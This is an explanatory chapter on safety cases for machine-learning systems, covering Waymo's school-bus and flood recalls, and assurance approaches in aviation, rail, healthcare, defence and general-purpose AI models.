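The violations continued. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from Austin's school district dated 20 November, reports 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those vehicles may still have been waiting for the fix. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

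According to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), Waymo maintained that the update had "meaningfully improved" its vehicles' performance. The Austin figures neither confirm nor refute this. If about six of the eight weeks after the letter were school weeks, the old rate would have produced an average of nine further violations. Even at that rate, there would be about a 12% chance of five or fewer.

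Human confirmation might have prevented the Cruise vehicle from dragging the pedestrian, but it can also fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the American accident investigators, describes an event on 12 January in which a vehicle stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to check whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. A safety case that relies on human confirmation therefore needs an SPI for wrong answers, which the operator could measure by including questions with known answers among the real ones.

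Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the road when school buses were running, and that the company refused. Waymo said it was confident its vehicles were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That total doesn't show who is safer unless we also know how often drivers encountered school buses. A temporary restriction would have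 been the better response to a known defect that puts children at risk.

Waymo did restrict its service in another case, after one of its empty vehicles drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The vehicle had detected the water and slowed down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, on the same day, Waymo restricted its service to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix. The company also suspended freeway service after its vehicles drove through construction zones at speed, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July.

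### Safety cases that update from field data

A dynamic safety case, which Wagner and Carlan call a "live" case, has links to field data and test results that are kept current. Software checks claims against the latest evidence and, when a file or component changes, marks the parts of the argument that depend on it. In 2022, Carlan and others proposed a method for this in which engineers annotate each link with its meaning so that a program can trace the effects of a change.

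The method would save a lot of searching in a case with hundreds of claims. But a program can only follow links that somebody has recorded. It would have flagged Waymo's school-bus claim only if an engineer had already recorded that the claim depended on predictions about what the bus would do. A claim can also stay marked green for months because its SPI measures the wrong thing.

Loba and colleagues address the process around such tools. They found no earlier life cycle designed specifically for the safety arguments of automated vehicles, and propose one with three phases: setting a baseline, developing the argument along with the system, and maintaining it continuously after release. They demonstrate it on an example argument about how a vehicle responds when it leaves its operational design domain. The example shows how engineers would revise an argument, but not whether they would do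 so in time when a fleet is already on the road.

Public records show the parts of this process working. Waymo's monitoring detected an unusual event, its engineers traced the behaviour to a release, and after the flood the company changed the operating limits of 3,791 vehicles within a day. The recall reports don't mention a safety case, so we can't tell from them whether a structured argument helped. A field trial could measure how long a developer takes to get from the first warning to a decision, which took Waymo 38 days in the case of the school buses.

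## Safety cases outside road vehicles

If the shuttle's camera network were used in an aircraft, a train or a hospital scanner, its developer would still have to argue from test results to a claim about people's safety. But the acceptance criterion and the authority that judges the argument would be different. In some sectors, a standard already lays out most of the argument, so the developer would write little of it.

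### Aviation: assuring the learning instead of the code

In civil aviation, a manufacturer largely shows that a system is safe by meeting a list of objectives, which grows with the harm a failure could do. For software, many of these objectives depend on people being able to read the code. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, draw on work by Dmitriev and colleagues to explain why this fails for a neural network. One reason is the missing link between requirements and parameters. Another is that code coverage, the usual measure of how much of the code the tests exercise, is a poor check on a network. In an ordinary program, code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. A network's program has such a simple flow that one random image can exercise most of it, even if the network misses a pedestrian in that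 image.

In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. In a passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA describes this approach as shifting the effort to the data, the training and the verification of the trained model. It names generalisation as the main challenge. The developer has to give reasons why a model trained on a sample will perform well enough on data it has never processed.

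| What the developer has to show | Conventional software | Learning assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The design does what the aircraft needs | Each piece of code traces to a requirement | The data represent the declared operating domain and have correct labels |
| The tests leave no important gap | The tests cover every requirement and the code | The test data cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions in that domain |
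| The result will hold in service | Reviewers and testers find no departure from the requirements | The model generalises to new data and tolerates small disturbances |

The work resembles the stages of AMLAS, but here EASA sets the objectives. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say that how to meet these objectives is an open question, since EASA prescribes neither tools nor processes. Their proposal starts from how people will use the system and works down to an operational design domain for the learned component alone. The developer can then compare the data with that domain.

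EASA (2026) sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to people. At Level 0 the AI analyses information without a link to a decision, at Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time, as a driverless shuttle would. EASA's first proposed rules, published in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act, cover only systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. So far, only draft guidance covers Level 3. EASA (2026) opened it for comment until 12 August, together with material on reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

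### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have been writing a joint standard since 2019 that is due to set more detailed objectives. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, introduces the "machine-learning constituent". This is one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, which the developer assures as one unit. In an aircraft version of the shuttle's detector, the constituent would include the network and the program that crops its images. The existing standards would still apply to the rest.

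The first issue covers only supervised models that finish learning before they enter service, and only up to assurance level C on a scale where A is the strictest. Level C is for failures with "major" effects, such as a much higher workload for the crew, while failures that could kill somebody call for A or B. Pai's detector for "No Entry" signs on taxiways could qualify because its failure counts as minor, but the shuttle's network could not, because nothing else on the shuttle would protect a pedestrian it missed. SAE International and EUROCAE say the limit guards against the uncertainty of a new technology. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors.

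The slides describe a deployed model, like other software, as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted errors. These two descriptions are consistent only if someone has already decided which error rate counts as correct. The standard can't supply that rate, so it has to come from the aircraft's safety assessment, much as the shuttle's 10⁻⁶ came from a collision budget.

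The standard's publication has been delayed repeatedly. Thomas and Conrad report an earlier plan to publish at the end of 2024. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the slides from that August give a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a later target, the third quarter of 2026, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December. EASA's first proposal refers to the 2025 draft, so developers currently have to plan around a proposed rule and an unfinished standard, both of which may change. A second issue of the standard is meant to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

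Thomas and Conrad also mention an alternative closer to a safety case, the "overarching properties" described by Holloway at NASA. Instead of meeting detailed objectives, the developer argues that the specification captures what people want (intent), that the system meets the specification (correctness), and that anything beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Innocuity may be the hardest to argue for a network, because unwanted behavior is spread over the same parameters as useful behavior, so an engineer can't locate and disable it like an unneeded function in a program.

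### Rail: a standard without guidance and a target of 1%

EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when developers may use it, within what limits, or how to implement and certify it. Thomas and Conrad attribute this to a certification framework still built around conventional programs. They expect the rail industry to adapt the work of the car and aviation industries over the coming years.

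A developer has to find its own acceptance criterion. European railway law offers three ways to do so, but none works well for a neural network that detects obstacles on the track. The developer could follow an accepted code of practice, but no industry has one for safety-critical machine learning. It could compare the train with a similar system already in service, but driverless metros run on protected track. Or it could estimate the risk explicitly.

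If a train's obstacle detector is judged against a human driver, its targets depend on how the driver's performance is estimated. Simply assuming one human error in 1,000 hours leads to demanding targets. But Thomas and Conrad cite a statistical study of railway accidents which found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Drivers often have little chance of seeing an obstacle and reacting in time. A much weaker detector would be enough to match that record.

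The safe.trAIn project, which studied the safety of a driverless regional train, settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand. That is 10,000 times the failure rate allowed for the shuttle per critical encounter. By the zero-failure bound, about 300 representative tests without a failure would support it, compared with 3 million for the shuttle. Whether 1% is safe depends on how often a train meets an obstacle. If, for illustration, this happened once in 100,000 operating hours, a 1% failure rate would mean 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the same as the shuttle's collision budget. On a line with many unfenced footpaths, the same detector would miss far more obstacles per hour. Thomas and Conrad list obstacle frequency among the open issues, along with the human driver's role as a reference.

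The project's safety argument rests on five "pillars":

- development processes adapted to perception;
- unconventional forms of redundancy;
- enough understanding of what causes the system's behaviour;
- tests on real and simulated data;
- monitoring in operation, including checks for inputs unlike the training data.

The third is probably the weakest, for the same reasons that heat maps provide little reassurance. A separate programme at the French research institute Railenium organises the work by level instead, from the whole train, to the perception system, to the learned software.

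Thomas and Conrad favour splitting the operational design domain into many very small ones to recover some traceability. A "micro-domain" might be a person standing on straight track in light fog. Engineers can state the required behaviour for each one, check that the training data include it, and test it separately. The shuttle's developer did something similar with low sun and heavy rain, and ran into the main difficulty of having to think of every domain. If the training data are also good, Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component to reach "basic integrity", the lowest category in EN 50716, or perhaps the first safety level above it. Higher levels require additional independent checks, such as a comparison with a map or a conventional program that can override the network.

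### Healthcare: two safety cases and changes approved in advance

England already requires two safety cases for health software. The standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to write a clinical safety case for its product, and DCB0160 requires the hospital or other organisation that deploys the product to write one for its own use. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation each keep a hazard log and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who has to approve the case.

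The division between manufacturer and hospital suits learned components, because many of their hazards depend on where and how the product is used. Suppose a network marks suspected tumours on scans. The manufacturer can measure how many tumours it misses, but only the hospital can find out whether its scanner produces images like those in the training set, or whether tired radiologists have stopped looking closely at unmarked scans. For the shuttle, by contrast, one argument has to cover both the network and the control room. Both English standards address health software in general, so the manufacturer still needs a method such as AMLAS for the part of its argument about training and data.

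A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which discourages manufacturers from retraining a network even when better data are available. To address this, the FDA allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

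Unlike the auditors in the Dutch proposal for vehicles, the FDA reviews the particular changes and the tests they must pass, so it needs to read the pass marks carefully. If a plan allows each new version of the tumour network to find up to one percentage point fewer tumours than its predecessor, a network that starts at 94% could fall to 89% after five passing updates. The reviewer should insist on a comparison with the original version as well. A plan also can't cover a change that nobody foresaw. If the shuttle had such a plan, it might allow retraining with more images of umbrellas, but a new kind of scooter would probably need a fresh review.

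### Defence: Adelard's templates

The Nimrod inquiry showed that a safety case is of little use when its writers treat it as paperwork, and a template can make it easier to treat it that way. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, faced this problem when they wrote a set of templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the British Ministry of Defence. At one extreme, they write, a template resembles a standard will, in which the user only fills in the names. They wanted to provide scaffolding instead, a general structure with enough discussion of the difficulties to make users develop their own understanding.

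The templates use the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation and cover autonomous systems with learned components. The examples below, for a driverless army supply truck, are invented:

| Template | What the author has to argue | Question for the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety requirements | They are well defined, complete and valid | Does "person" include a soldier lying in camouflage? |
| Hazard analysis | Competent people used a suitable process and found the relevant scenarios and controls | Did they consider a road that somebody has blocked on purpose? |
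| Safety monitor | Guards watch the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour, and trigger a recovery | What should the truck do if stopping makes it a target? |
| Learned sensor | Real and simulated trials, together with the development process, give enough confidence | Did the trials include dust from the vehicle in front? |
| Adaptation | The agreed changes are adequate, and the team implements and deploys them correctly | Who tests a network retrained between two missions? |

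In one recurring pattern that is particularly useful for machine learning, a developer replaces a claim about a property, such as "the sensor is reliable", with the claim that the sensor meets a set of requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for a "side claim" that explains why the two are equivalent. The shuttle's developer replaced "detects pedestrians who are in view" with a limit of one failure in a million critical encounters. Writing the side claim would have raised the question of wheelchair users at once.

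Adelard built defeaters into the templates from the start, following its Assurance 2.0 approach, and held two workshops to collect them. Participants included staff from the ministry and Dstl, and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Answering a defeater adds claims and evidence to the structure, so a finished case should no longer look like the template. Bloomfield and colleagues are more cautious about calculating confidence from the remaining doubts, which they call a research topic. In many situations, they expect engineers simply to judge that a doubt no longer matters.

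In military use, an enemy can cause failures deliberately, which a failure rate doesn't capture. On the shuttle's route, a person whose clothes make the network miss her appears only by chance. An enemy who discovers a clothing pattern that does this can put it on every soldier, and a network that fails once in 1,000 encounters may then fail in all of them. A monitor or a second sensor is vulnerable in the same way if the enemy can obtain one and study it. A claim such as "at most one failure in 1,000" therefore holds only when nobody is trying to cause the failure, and the safety case's author has to state this as an assumption.

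### General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, meets fewer of the conditions that the shuttle's argument relies on. The shuttle has one route, which engineers can survey, but the same language model may summarise a contract and write control software, so there is no fixed operational design domain from which to list hazards. Its developer also discovers many of its capabilities only after training.

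Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose templates for such systems. They classify claims, arguments and evidence separately and then combine them into reusable patterns. The patterns deal with four problems: capabilities that emerge from testing, the lack of correct answers to test against, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Their five types of argument might look like this for such a system, with invented examples:

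| Type of argument | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrative | In 500 test tenders, the system applied every published criterion |
| Comparative | Its scores differ from an expert panel's by no more than two panels differ from each other |
| Causal or explanatory | The system never receives the bidders' names, so a name can't influence a score |
| Risk-based | A wrong score rarely changes the winner, and an official reviews each award |
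| Normative | The procedure complies with procurement law |

Nobody knows the "true" score of a bid, so developers may argue by comparison that the system is no worse than the existing panel. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often have to settle for this kind of argument, even when the existing system was never formally certified. If the panel has always undervalued small companies, a system that matches it will too. The causal argument looks stronger, but a bidder's identity may be obvious from its list of past projects, which would weaken the argument.

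Updates are harder to manage than on the shuttle, whose developer decides when to replace the network. A government department may rent its language model from a company that changes it without notice. The results from the 500 test tenders then apply to a model the department no longer uses. The department could require a fixed version in its contract and repeat the tests before accepting a new one, but this works only if the supplier agrees to keep the old version running.

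Recent work on safety cases for a model itself, rather than for one application, relies heavily on "inability" arguments. Lee and colleagues cite a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Such an argument doesn't have to address each use separately, because a model that lacks the capability can't cause that harm in any of them. The evidence consists mainly of failed attempts. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the zero-failure bound puts the success rate below 1%, but only for those tasks and for testers of that skill. Somebody with better prompts, more tools or the means to train the model further might succeed. If a new version of the model gains the capability, its developer needs a different argument, based on safeguards against misuse.

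In September 2026, OpenAI stated that safety cases should precede continued frontier training runs. This would move the decision from release to a stage when there is no finished model to test, so the claims would have to concern the training process: what the model can reach while it learns, how the developer would notice a dangerous capability, and who would stop the run. British nuclear operators offer a precedent, since they write a safety case before they build a reactor as well as before they run it. But they know the physics of the plant in advance, and an outside regulator reviews their case, which gives the public much more assurance than a case that a company writes and accepts by itself.

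### Whether the method transfers

The argument for using safety cases outside road vehicles is that a developer must state what it means by "safe" to write one. Lee and colleagues observe that debates about AI ethics often deal with harms nobody has yet measured, which makes it difficult to judge severity or set a threshold. If a developer makes an explicit claim with a stated comparison, critics can challenge it. The benefit Wilkinson saw in preparing a safety case could also carry over.

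Lee and colleagues may exaggerate how much safety cases for AI differ from traditional ones. They describe traditional cases as mostly deductive, with behaviour fixed by specifications and an argument that changes little after validation. Yet they concede that these cases already handle probabilities, human operators and drift in service. The shuttle's developer also learns what its network can do by testing it, and reopens much of the argument after each retraining, so language models pose an extreme form of a problem that developers already face.

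Safety engineers have stronger grounds for doubt. A safety case for a train or an aircraft relies on detailed standards, decades of failure data and inspectors who know the technology. Thomas and Conrad find no accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning in any industry, so a case for a general-purpose model has little to rely on. Leveson's objection about confirmation bias also applies more strongly to such a case, because weak evidence makes it easier for an author to find what they hoped for. And if nobody can list the model's uses, a reviewer can't tell how many hazards are missing from the case.

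The aviation committee faced much less uncertainty, about small models with a single task, and responded by restricting what its standard allows. Developers of general-purpose models could similarly write cases for named applications, as Lee and colleagues do for tenders, and restrict other uses until they have evidence to support them. Their models would lose much of the generality that customers pay for, and the restrictions would protect people only if users couldn't easily get around them.
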